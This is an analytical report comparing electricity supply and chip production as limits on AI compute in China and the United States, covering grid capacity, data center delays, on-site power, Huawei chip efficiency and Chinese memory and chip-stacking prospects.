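China also needs enough power at the busiest hour of the year, which averages don't show. In February, the China Electricity Council estimated that the 400 GW it expected to be added in 2026 would provide only about 100 GW of "effective" capacity, according to 廖 (2026), in *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*. Peak demand would also grow by about 100 GW. By that measure, about three-quarters of the new capacity can't be counted on when demand peaks, and China's safety margin is not growing. Data centers run day and night, so they add about as much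 to peak demand as to average demand.

China already has a margin of generating capacity over peak demand. *中电联:预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过4亿千瓦* (青山, 2026) reports that the Council expected demand to peak at 1,570 to 1,630 GW in 2026. At the end of October, China had about 2,120 GW of plants other than wind and solar, 490 GW more than the highest forecast peak. Much of that surplus is unavailable at any given moment, because rivers run low, plants close for repairs and some power can't reach the places that need it. But even a tenth of it would be 49 GW, about 25 times what Huawei's 2026 chips would need.

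### Coal plants, long lines and storage

Coal provides most of the backup. China's thermal plants, which burn mainly coal, had just over 1,500 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, 6% more than a year earlier, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). Coal plants sell less electricity as wind and solar expand, and some would close if sales were their only income, so the government also pays them to stay available. In early 2026 it said it would extend these payments to gas plants and storage. Developers proposed or revived plans for another 161 GW of coal plants in 2025.

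China's best wind and solar sites are far from its biggest cities, so it has built 46 ultra-high-voltage transmission lines. Doubling a line's voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power and cuts the energy lost as heat by three-quarters, which makes it practical to send electricity across the country. China can now send 370 GW between provinces, almost a quarter of its peak demand. It spent 639.5 billion yuan (about $95 billion) on its grid in 2025, according to 联合资信's *2026年电力行业分析* (2026).

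China's energy storage capacity reached 213 GW at the end of 2025, 54% more than a year earlier. About two-thirds of it uses newer technologies, mainly lithium batteries. The rest is pumped hydro, which pumps water uphill when power is plentiful and releases it through turbines later. These figures measure how much power storage can deliver at once, not how long it lasts. A battery that lasts a few hours can store afternoon solar power for the evening, but it can't keep a data center running through a windless week.

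A data center that relied only on solar would need an enormous site, with almost 8 GW of panels for 1 GW of continuous power and enough batteries to last through the night and long cloudy spells. It is much easier to connect to the grid and let coal or hydro plants fill the gaps. Using coal makes it harder to meet the government's plan for renewables to supply 80% of data centers' electricity by 2030, up from 11% in 2023. But the gaps in solar power don't limit how many chips China can run if it accepts the emissions.

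### Moving data centers west

China also moves computing to where electricity is plentiful. Under a policy called "East Data, West Computing", the government encourages companies in the crowded east to use data centers in the west and north. The research firm Wood Mackenzie projects that eight national computing hubs will hold more than 70% of China's computing capacity through 2060 (China Daily, *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030*, 2026). One hub, in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, has its own wind turbines and batteries (Liu, *China Bets on Renewable Energy to Gain an AI Edge*, 2026). In the southwestern province of Guizhou, data services used 95% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

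Distance is a weaker obstacle for chatbots than Wood Mackenzie implies by expecting real-time AI services to stay in the east, close to their users. Light in an optical fiber takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km and back, while DeepSeek's users typically waited 280 milliseconds for the first word of an answer. Financial trading needs faster responses, but model training doesn't need to be near users.

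Some data centers in western China have more space than their chips need, and about a quarter of the racks around Horinger are reportedly empty. Empty racks waste money, but new chips could go into these buildings, which already have electricity.

Local grids are a more serious limit. Data centers have already strained the power supply in some areas, according to AsiaOne's *China's push for green power use in AI projects faces hurdles* (2026), and Wood Mackenzie expects some new ones to be built outside the hubs because the hubs' grids are full. Data centers could help by using less power when demand is high. Wang Zelin of the State Grid Jibei research institute estimates that if 15% of their demand were adjustable, the grid would need much less expansion over the next three to five years. But AI chips are so expensive that owners want to run them constantly. Pei Shanpeng, a director at the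 State Power Investment Corporation, told an industry conference in June that data centers "cannot really adjust" their consumption much.

Direct lines from wind and solar farms to data centers would avoid some of the congestion. But grid companies may resist them because they would lose sales while still having to pay for the lines they have built.

Electricity is hardest to supply in summer. The China Electricity Council expected tight supplies in some southwestern, central and eastern provinces in the summer of 2026, but thought transfers from other provinces would cover nearly all of the shortfall. Inner Mongolia and Gansu, which have large data center hubs and strong wind and sun, are outside those regions, which is another reason to build data centers in the north and west.

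In those regions, the more common problem is too much power at the wrong time. When lines are full or demand is low, grid operators order wind and solar farms to reduce their output, a practice called curtailment. China's generating capacity grew 16% in 2025 while consumption grew only 5%, which by itself would reduce the average plant's operating hours by about 9%, almost exactly as much as they fell. Grengy Solar links the drop partly to curtailment, but it shows that China is building plants faster than it needs their electricity and is weak evidence of how much wind and solar power is wasted.

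### How much electricity data centers use

Internet data services in China used 89.2 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, or about 12 GW on average, according to the National Energy Administration (国家能源局) release *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). That was 41% more than a year earlier, but only 1% of national consumption.

Other uses of electricity are growing by larger amounts than data services. Data services used about 26 TWh more than in the same months of 2025, or 8% of the total increase. Charging and battery swapping for electric vehicles used 54 TWh more, and high-tech and equipment manufacturing used about 84 TWh more. Weather also affects demand. Households used about 7 TWh less in October 2026 than in October 2025, when eastern and central China were much warmer. That drop equaled nearly three-quarters of the electricity data services used in October 2026.

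Four older, energy-intensive industries together used 0.8% less electricity in October than a year earlier, according to *10月居民生活用电量同比下降6.4%* (周, 2026). This is one reason total consumption has grown more slowly than expected. In April, the China Electricity Council forecast consumption of 10,900 to 11,000 TWh for 2026. If growth stays at 3.7%, the total will be about 10,750 TWh, leaving 150 to 250 TWh of the forecast unused. That is more than data services will use all year by the official count.

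The official count of data centers' electricity use may be too low. Wood Mackenzie puts their use at about 2% of China's consumption, or roughly 200 TWh a year. The National Energy Administration's category may leave out data centers that banks, telecom companies and other businesses run for themselves. Outsiders can't easily check, because Chinese technology companies usually publish only their total energy use. Tang found this in Greenpeace's study of 25 companies (*4 trends to better understand China's data centers and their electricity demand*).

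Wood Mackenzie's figure may also be too high. It equals an average draw of about 23 GW, while Everlyn and colleagues count just over 24 GW of data center capacity in China. Those data centers would have to run at almost full power all year, which is unlikely when so many have empty racks. The true figure is probably between the two estimates. AI accounts for only part of this electricity use. At Horinger's rate, the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk found inside China would draw less than 4 GW.

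Forecasts for 2030 are much higher:

| Forecast | Data center electricity use |
|---|---|
| China Electricity Council, July 2026 | 800 TWh in 2030, about 6% of national consumption |
| Wood Mackenzie, September 2026 | 774 TWh in 2030, 6% of national consumption |
| Pei Shanpeng, June 2026 | Growth of 300–500 TWh between 2026 and 2030, or 18% of all growth |

The Council expects computing's electricity use to grow by over 100 TWh each year, according to a page on the trading site Webull that summarizes its annual report. The official figure for data services is growing by only about 31 TWh a year. Even if true consumption is twice the official figure and growing at the same percentage rate, growth would have to speed up considerably to match the Council's forecast.

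China would also need enough chips to use the electricity. Wood Mackenzie's forecast implies that data centers will use about 65 GW more on average by 2030. If AI chips account for half of that, and a fifth of their share goes to cooling and losses, the rest of that half would run about 12 million H100e at Horinger's rate, 14 times what Huawei makes in 2026. More efficient chips would increase that number. The forecasts therefore seem to depend on either far more AI chips than China can now make or a huge expansion of ordinary computing.

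China could supply that much electricity. An extra 65 GW is slightly less than the average output of the wind and solar farms China built in 2025 alone. The country would also need more coal plants, storage or other backup to meet the demand at night.

### Cheap power and Chinese chips

Some local governments subsidize electricity to promote Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had increased subsidies that cut power bills by up to half for some large data centers, and that those using foreign chips did not qualify. The subsidies partly offset the cost of the extra electricity that Chinese chips need.

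How much that helps depends on the chip. The table assumes that electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the chips run constantly for five years, and that each unit of compute uses as much power as at Horinger. It leaves out cooling.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,000 | $37,000 |
| Electricity over five years | $4,300 | $2,800 |
| Saving if the bill is halved | $2,100 | $1,400 |
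| Saving as a share of the chip's price | 13% | 4% |

The electricity subsidy saves users of the 950DT much less than the recent rise in the chip's price, and far too little to offset Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per dollar. The subsidy makes Huawei's chips more attractive to companies that could get Nvidia's instead, which helps Huawei when it has chips to spare. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, cheaper electricity mostly lets customers pay more for the same limited supply.

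## Which limit binds harder, American electricity or Chinese chips?

China's shortage of chips binds much harder. Power problems delay many American data centers by months and some by years, but the United States still added 8.5 GW of data centers in 2025 and will add much more in 2026. All the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 1 GW to run at the efficiency of SpaceX's Colossus 2. American electricity could become a much tighter limit from 2027, because chip production is growing faster than the grid.

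### How late are American data centers?

Forecasts of new American capacity differ widely. The table compares those in Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) and SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026). It also includes forecasts from the research firms IIR Energy and SynMax, reported in Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026).

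| Forecast | Additions in 2026 (GW) | Additions in 2027 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | 13.6 | 36.3 |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | 21 | |
| IIR Energy, August 2026 | | about 37 |
| SynMax, August 2026 | | low 20s |

Goldman Sachs's "scheduled" additions seem to allow for delays already. The 13.6 GW is almost exactly the 2.2 GW completed in the first quarter plus the 11.5 GW the bank forecast for the rest of the year after adjusting for late projects. In the past, about 72% of the data centers due within a year opened on time. The bank now expects about 60% to do so, and 50% over two years.

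Some reports suggested a much worse year. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the projects due in 2026 could face delays. News sites later turned a similar estimate into a claim that half of American capacity was delayed or canceled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reply that Sightline found only about 5 GW under construction in the United States, while the two largest cloud companies alone were building more. They sell a competing forecast, but they are probably right. Adding 5 GW to the 2.2 GW finished by March would still give 2026 less new capacity than 2025, which neither forecast in the table expects.

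Satellite pictures show more modest delays. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, SynMax found that about 40% of American AI data centers due in 2026 may run more than three months late, although the companies deny it. If 40% of a year's capacity arrives three months late, the country is missing a tenth of a year's additions at any given time.

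The outlook for 2027 is more worrying. Of the 37 GW that IIR Energy expects, about 20 GW is in projects that had not begun clearing land by early August 2026, and the median project takes 18 months once clearing begins. SynMax's lower forecast therefore looks more realistic, though it is still more than twice what the United States added in 2025.

Electricity is only one cause of these delays. Goldman Sachs finds that shortages of labor and supplies are the most common causes. Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, expected 100 MW at its New Jersey site by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW, mainly because of late deliveries and slower installation than planned, which more power plants would not have fixed.

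### Why electricity is slow to arrive

Developers have asked for far more electricity than they will use. In April 2026, requests for large connections in Texas exceeded 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand of 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of that to be phantom demand, since developers often apply in several places and build in one. Nationally, Business Report counts about 600 GW of projects still looking for power and 183 GW with signed agreements. The queues exaggerate the shortage, but they also delay serious projects. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* found that a grid connection can take up to seven years.

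New power plants can also serve less extra demand than their capacity suggests. The US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports that the country added 53 GW in 2025 and that developers planned another 86 GW for 2026. Solar panels, batteries and wind turbines make up 93% of that plan. Grid planners rate a new plant by its effective load carrying capability (ELCC), the extra demand the grid can serve with the plant at the same risk of blackouts. By that measure, Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to gain barely 15 GW a year, which data centers have to share with everyone else.

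Solar plants get low ratings because they all produce at the same hours. From December 2020 to September 2025, peak solar output in Texas rose from 4 to 29.8 GW, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. The value of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of its value in the most expensive hour. Batteries have a similar problem. Once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to prevent shortages of up to four hours, the remaining risk comes from longer shortages.

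Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that US spare firm capacity is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, fell about 6.5 GW short of its target in its auction for the year starting in mid-2027. It has offered or signed connection agreements for about 57 GW of new plants, but developers often don't build them. Since 2020, developers have withdrawn 24 GW of projects after signing, mostly because of problems with permits, supply or financing.

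Gas plants could provide firm power, but the United States will add less than 10 GW of them per year in 2026 and 2027. The wait for a gas turbine, or for the transformer that connects a plant to the grid, has grown from about 18 months to three or four years. Data centers also need transformers, and *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie survey that found an average wait of 128 weeks for large ones. A data center takes about two years to build, so if a developer orders the transformer when construction starts, the finished building could be without power for almost six months.

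The shortage of transformers and similar equipment may get worse. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect supply to fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages possible by 2030 (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). Yury Dvorkin, the lead researcher, says utilities have to bid against data center developers who can pay extra for speed. AI companies will therefore probably get more than their share of the equipment, while households pay higher bills.

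By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed bans or pauses on new data centers. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed these proposals because they mostly covered places with little construction. For example, Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, but the state had less than 5 MW planned. Their argument looks weaker after the November elections. The analytics firm Orennia then estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risks, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Much of that capacity is probably speculative, but companies do want to build in these states.

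### Power plants at the data center

Many developers have stopped waiting for the grid and are building their own power plants, usually fueled by natural gas. In 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that every major AI cluster except Elon Musk's ran on grid power. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power equipment, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026.

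Gas turbines helped Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, open a 140 MW data center in Memphis in 122 days. For Colossus 2, xAI put the power plant across the state line in Mississippi, where turbines could run for up to a year without an air permit. In March 2026, Mississippi approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. OpenAI is about to open a 1.4 GW site in Texas that uses more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each. The engines total at least 2.1 GW because a site without a grid connection needs spare engines and power for cooling.

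Some companies will accept more interruptions to get power sooner. Data centers traditionally aim to run 99.999% of the time, but Meta left out backup generators at many of its AI sites and designed them for 99%, which allows 88 hours of downtime a year. Other companies use generators made from the engines of retired aircraft. These are inefficient, but a data center that uses them can start running in two years, according to *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

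Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site power to supply only about 3 GW of American data centers by the end of 2026, equal to 4% of the capacity ordered. Forecasts for later years differ. Goldman Sachs expected on-site plants to meet a quarter to a third of new data center demand through 2030, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026). Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site plants to power well over half of new data centers from 2028.

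Oracle's planned data center in New Mexico, which would serve OpenAI, shows what can go wrong with air permits for gas power. A plant needs a much longer federal review if it could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year when running nonstop. The developers split the site's power supply into two gas plants and asked for limits of 248.9 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The public submitted about 7,155 comments.

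In April 2026 the developers replaced the turbines with cleaner fuel cells, which still need gas. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle said in June that it expected the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power before 2029. In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which a company uses when events outside its control keep it from meeting a contract. An on-site plant avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it still needs permits, turbines and gas.

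### Flexible demand

Grids have enough power plants to meet demand in the few hours a year when it peaks, and many of those plants are idle the rest of the time. A data center that cuts its consumption during peak hours can use existing plants. *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI guide (Ostrovsky, 2026), reports that if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25% in this way, the grid would have room for another 76 GW of demand, equal to several years of American data center construction. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* describes a Duke University study that reached the same conclusion about the existing grid.

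A 0.25% cut equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, estimated that delaying a 1 GW data center by three months costs about $10 billion in revenue. At that rate, 22 hours would cost about $100 million, far less than the roughly $5 billion cost of an on-site power plant.

Few data centers do this yet. Ostrovsky notes that they would already be doing it if it were easy, and Ontiveros and colleagues expect contracts and regulation to slow it down. A national total also doesn't show whether the lines and transformers near a given site can carry the power. Under a Texas rule that took effect in July 2026, a data center can connect at its full size sooner if it lets the grid operator reduce its consumption when lines are overloaded.

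Batteries can cover short peaks, so that the chips don't have to stop.

### Why companies can afford expensive power

Based on Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2, a data center with 1 GW of IT power costs about $38 billion. A $5 billion on-site power plant would add 13%. For a site on the grid, electricity is a smaller share of the cost. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and cooling and losses take a fifth of it, the annual bill is about $0.9 billion. The data center costs $7.6 billion a year when spread over five years. Electricity is then about a tenth of the total, so doubling its price would raise the total by about 10%.

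The potential revenue is much larger than either cost. Holbrook and colleagues write that an AI company can earn $100 billion a year from 1 GW, so it could pay for a power plant with about 20 days of revenue. New capacity can't all earn this much, since 20 GW would have to bring in $2 trillion a year. Huang's estimate implies a more believable $40 billion a year per gigawatt, and the power plant would still cost about six weeks of revenue.

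Ostrovsky is optimistic because companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power as well. The argument is convincing over several years, because high prices lead manufacturers to build more turbines and transformers. There are already signs of this. Holbrook and colleagues now count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data center power, up from 12 a year ago. The argument is weaker for 2027, because most of the equipment will have to come from existing factories and spending more can't speed up a pipeline review.

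### How much power do the chips need?

The comparison with China depends on how much electricity each country's chips use for the same compute. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system draws about 559 kilowatts and Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips about 145. Dividing by the compute of each gives rates close to Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger and Colossus 2:

| | IT power per H100e (kilowatts) |
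|---|---|
| Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell chips | 0.8 |
| Colossus 2 | 0.85 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 1.9 |
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 2.1 |
| Huawei Horinger, next Ascend 950 building | 3.6 |

Huawei's systems therefore use about 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same compute. The last row is surprising because newer chips normally use less power for the same compute. It comes from Epoch AI's projection that a building opening in early 2028 will add 135 MW and 37,000 H100e. The estimate is rough, but it makes some sense because the Ascend 950 has less arithmetic capacity than the 910C and probably uses a lot of its power for memory and networking. The H100e also counts 8-bit arithmetic, so it doesn't reflect the 950's ability to run twice as fast on 4-bit numbers.

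The next table shows how much power a year's production would need at each country's current rate. The figures in brackets include cooling and losses, again assuming that these take a fifth of a site's electricity.

| Production in 2026 | At Horinger's rate | At Colossus 2's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei: 880,000 H100e | 1.8 GW (2.3 GW) | 0.7 GW (0.9 GW) |
| Nvidia: 23 million H100e | 48 GW (60 GW) | 20 GW (24 GW) |

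Even if all the Ascend 950s used as much power as the planned building at Horinger, Huawei's total would rise only from 1.8 to about 2.7 GW, a trivial load for China.

Power would become a serious strain if China made as much compute as Nvidia does without improving its chips. One year's production would then need 60 GW, slightly more than all the growth in Chinese electricity demand in 2025. AI chips run for around five years, so after five years of such production they would use 300 GW, about a quarter of the electricity China generates today. China could probably build enough power plants to supply that, but AI would compete with factories and electric cars for the electricity.

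More efficient chips would reduce the electricity AI needs. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year. China will struggle to match that pace, because much of the improvement comes from newer process nodes that SMIC can't yet make.

By the same arithmetic, the United States is close to its own limit. If 72% of Nvidia's 2026 chips go there, they will need about 14 GW of IT power, or 18 GW with cooling. That falls between two forecasts of new data center capacity for the year, 13.6 GW from Goldman Sachs and 21 GW from SemiAnalysis. Google's chips will need some of that capacity too. The United States therefore has roughly enough new data centers for its new chips, with little to spare.

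### The "electron gap"

OpenAI's case for an "electron gap" is stronger than the total-capacity statistics it used suggest. American developers plan to add 86 GW in 2026, not far short of the 100 GW a year that Christopher Lehane asked for, but most of it is solar panels and batteries. Firm capacity is a better measure for data centers that run day and night. The China Electricity Council expected the 400 GW of additions it forecast for 2026 to provide about 100 GW of effective capacity, while SemiAnalysis estimated 15 GW for the United States. By this measure, China is adding almost seven times as much as the United States, rather than less than five times as much. The gap is real, although the two estimates use different methods and China's peak demand is also growing by about 100 GW a year.

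Musk's argument is about growth rates. The compute sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, the power that new chips need still grows 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, the 18 GW that Nvidia's American chips need in 2026 would become about 32 GW in 2027 and 57 GW in 2028, while the grid's firm capacity grows by 15 to 20 GW a year. If SynMax is right that the United States will complete only 20-odd GW of data centers in 2027, around 30% of that year's new chips would sit unused unless their owners sent them abroad or retired older chips.

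Several analysts worry that power shortages could hold back American AI. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the tightest limit on American compute and describes "a severe near-term supply crunch." Samantha Dart of Goldman Sachs said in January 2026 that power shortages could eventually let China pull ahead, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). Liu reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centers will need 97 GW by 2028, with a shortfall of 70 GW, or 33 GW after counting on-site gas, fuel cells and nuclear power.

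However, these forecasts compare American supply with what American companies want. Even with Morgan Stanley's 33 GW shortfall, American data centers would get 64 GW, about two-thirds of what they need. Judging whether China could overtake the United States requires comparing that shortfall with what Chinese chips can do.

The American problem looks small by that comparison. If the United States completes only 22 GW of data centers in 2027, and they fit as many H100e per gigawatt as Colossus 2, they would have room for about 21 million H100e, or 23 times what Huawei makes in 2026. Even if half of the space went to ordinary computing, there would be room for 12 times Huawei's output. Unlimited free electricity would not give China more chips, because Huawei already sells all it can make and China has the power to run them.

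Epoch AI's researchers have become less worried about power. Their earlier study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, concluded that power would probably limit the largest training runs before chip manufacturing did. In December 2025, Epoch AI argued in a newsletter that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think." Both views can be right, because a single training run needs its power in one place or a few connected places, while a country's total compute can be spread over hundreds of sites.

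Construction in 2026 supports the later view. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 0.3 GW running in April, according to Epoch AI, and 0.8 GW in November. The size of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire makes the same case by looking at Chinese chip production. He found that Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia even if it made far more chips than anyone expected. His argument holds even if American power supplies are inadequate, as long as the United States can run more than a small fraction of the chips it buys, which it clearly can.

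The power shortage could still matter because it reduces the American lead and could push American companies to put more of their chips in other countries, where the US government has less control over them. The shortage would matter more if China's chip production grew many times over while American construction stalled.

### Signs that the limit has moved

If electricity became the main limit in the United States, chip prices would fall and the rent for data center space with power would rise. Companies would also replace old chips early to free up electricity. Epoch AI finds that chips use only about 40% of the power in an AI data center, so an H100 rated at 0.7 kilowatts needs about 1.75 kilowatts in total. Chips like those at Colossus 2 would get about 1.6 times as much compute as H100s from the same electricity. If owners scrapped working H100s to power newer chips, that would be clear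 evidence that power had become scarcer than chips.

In November 2026, the evidence still suggested that chip supply was a tighter limit than electricity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* introduces a guide, updated that month, to why demand for AI chips continues to exceed supply. A growing number of finished data centers without electricity, or of Nvidia customers asking for later deliveries, would be an early sign that electricity was becoming the tighter limit.

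In China, the signs that electricity had become the tighter limit would be full racks in the western data centers, falling prices for Huawei's chips and new sites waiting for a grid connection. For now, data centers around Horinger still have empty racks and Huawei is raising its prices. Power is unlikely to limit China's AI compute nationally while China makes fewer than about 10 million H100e a year, which is more than ten times Huawei's output in 2026, although local grids could still delay individual sites. At Horinger's rate, 10 million H100e would need about 26 GW with cooling, almost half of the growth in China's electricity demand in 2025.

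## What could close the compute gap after 2028?

More Chinese-made memory could narrow the compute gap by 2030, but probably would not close it. Huawei's other projects, stacked logic dies and Chinese lithography machines, are unlikely to add much compute before the 2030s. Only the loss of TSMC's factories in Taiwan could quickly erase the American lead in new chips, and even then the United States would keep the chips it already has.

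| Route | Earliest date it could matter | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| More Chinese HBM | 2028–2030 | Low yields, then a shortage of logic dies |
| Stacked logic dies | 2030 | Yield and heat in large chips |
| Chinese DUV machines | Around 2030 | Reliability, and very few machines a year |
| Chinese EUV machines | After 2030 | A weak light source and no production machine |
| Looser American controls | 2027 | Opposition in Congress, and Beijing's preference for Chinese chips |
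| Loss of Taiwan's chip factories | Any time | The enormous cost of a war, to China as well |

### More Chinese memory

According to Epoch AI, analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030, and the share it uses for HBM could rise from 9% in 2026 to more than 30%. Together, those changes would give CXMT about ten times as much HBM capacity as at the end of 2026. XMC, JHICC and Swaysure could add more. By some estimates, China's total DRAM capacity will reach 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030.

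Epoch AI also tests a more optimistic case, in which China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them, or 600,000, for HBM. That is 18 times as many HBM wafers a month as at the end of 2026. By a rough calculation, Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. This is at least 13 times what it makes in 2026, but only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. That comparison favors Huawei because it gives Huawei two more years to grow. If Nvidia's output grew by 50% a year after 2028, Huawei would make 5 to 8% as much as Nvidia in 2030.

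Extra memory wafers explain only part of this growth. The optimistic case has about 5.5 times as many HBM wafers as Epoch AI forecasts for the end of 2028, but at least 12 times as much compute as Huawei would make that year with Chinese HBM. Each wafer would therefore have to support two to three times as much compute, through better yields and chips that do more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory.

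SMIC would also have to produce enough advanced wafers. Making 12 to 18 million H100e in a year would take about 60,000 to 95,000 wafers a month at the Ascend 950's estimated compute per wafer. That is most of the 100,000 a month that China hopes to reach by 2027 or 2028 for all its chip designers. Running a year's production would take 31 to 47 GW of electricity, including cooling, at Horinger's power use per H100e. That is more than half of the growth in Chinese demand in 2025. China's ability to build power plants quickly would then be an advantage, because the United States would struggle to add that much firm power in a year.

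The analyst firm Futurum is more hopeful about Chinese memory. Its *Escape Velocity* puts CXMT one product cycle behind SK Hynix, which shipped HBM3E in volume in 2024. Futurum expects CXMT to have a chance to catch up in 2028, when the industry moves from HBM4 to HBM5. This assessment looks too generous. Futurum describes CXMT as already shipping the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026, but CXMT was still not making it in volume in late November. Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind.

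Huawei could also make more chips like the 950PR, which does not use HBM. Its published plans through 2029 show no sign of this, though a severe shortage could change them. New kinds of AI models that need less memory speed would make such chips more useful but would also help Nvidia.

### Faster chips and LogicFolding

Huawei plans to double its chips' computing power with each generation, with the Ascend 960 due in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). It had planned to ship its large 960 systems in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 in the fourth quarter of 2028. In September 2026 it moved the launch of the 960DT up to early 2027, according to Thompson's *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* (2026). An earlier launch does not give Huawei more memory or wafers, so the first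 960s may be scarce.

Doubling the speed of each chip also does not double Huawei's total compute. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same SMIC process as the 950, and the 970 to use one only about 20% denser. Most of the fourfold gain from the 950 to the 970 would therefore have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. If density provides a factor of 1.2, each 970 would need about 3.3 times as much of SMIC's silicon as a 950, even before counting the lower yield of larger dies.

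Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which places one layer of logic on top of another and splits circuits between them. Signals that would have crossed the die on long wires travel a short vertical distance instead, so the chip can run faster and use less power. LogicFolding needs hybrid bonding, which directly joins tiny copper pads on the two surfaces, because the solder bumps used in HBM are too large and too far apart.

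Stacking could also bring data to the processor faster. Memory normally sits beside the logic die and connects along its edge. Doubling a die's length and width gives it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice as much edge for connections. Memory stacked above or below the die can connect across its whole surface, so the number of connections can grow as fast as the area for arithmetic.

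Huawei is introducing LogicFolding in phone chips first. It says that partly folding its 2026 Kirin processor into two layers increased transistor density by 54%, cut power use by 41% and raised peak clock speed by 13%. The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030. Huawei is targeting 400 million transistors per square millimeter for its phone chips in 2031, which it compares to a 1.4 nm process.

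These densities include the transistors in every layer but the area of only one. A folded chip still needs two layers of silicon, so LogicFolding does not get more transistors out of each SMIC wafer. It could make Huawei's chips faster and more efficient, but it would do much less for total compute if the supply of logic wafers were the main limit. Huawei also seems to count transistors generously. Its figure for 2025 is 155 million per square millimeter, while Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million in the phone chip it released that year.

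Yield is the main obstacle to folding a large AI chip. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone die with a 70% yield. With the same density of defects, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. A folded chip needs two good dies, so about half of folded phone chips would work, but only 1 to 2% of those made from 800 mm² dies. With 400 mm² dies, as in the Ascend 950, about 12% of folded chips would work. LogicFolding depends mostly on bonding whole wafers, so manufacturers cannot discard bad dies before bonding. Heat is also a bigger problem in AI chips, which use hundreds of watts, compared with about 10 for a phone processor.

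China has strengths here. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for flash memory, though flash runs cooler and tolerates more defects than logic. China also seems to be buying more bonding machines, which export controls mostly don't cover. Its share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of hybrid bonders, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. To stack three or more layers, however, Huawei will need some of the restricted tools that make vertical connections through silicon. By Huawei's count, two layers can hold at most about 310 million transistors per square millimeter, so the 2031 target probably requires a third layer or a denser circuit design.

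Even if LogicFolding works, Nvidia expects to stack logic sooner and with denser dies. Its Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly use TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that two such layers would hold over 500 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with 137 million for the Ascend chips of that time. Huawei's density target for 2031 is below what Nvidia may reach in 2028. TSMC also plans to more than double the maximum size of its chip packages between 2026 and 2028, which would let Nvidia place more stacked dies side by side.

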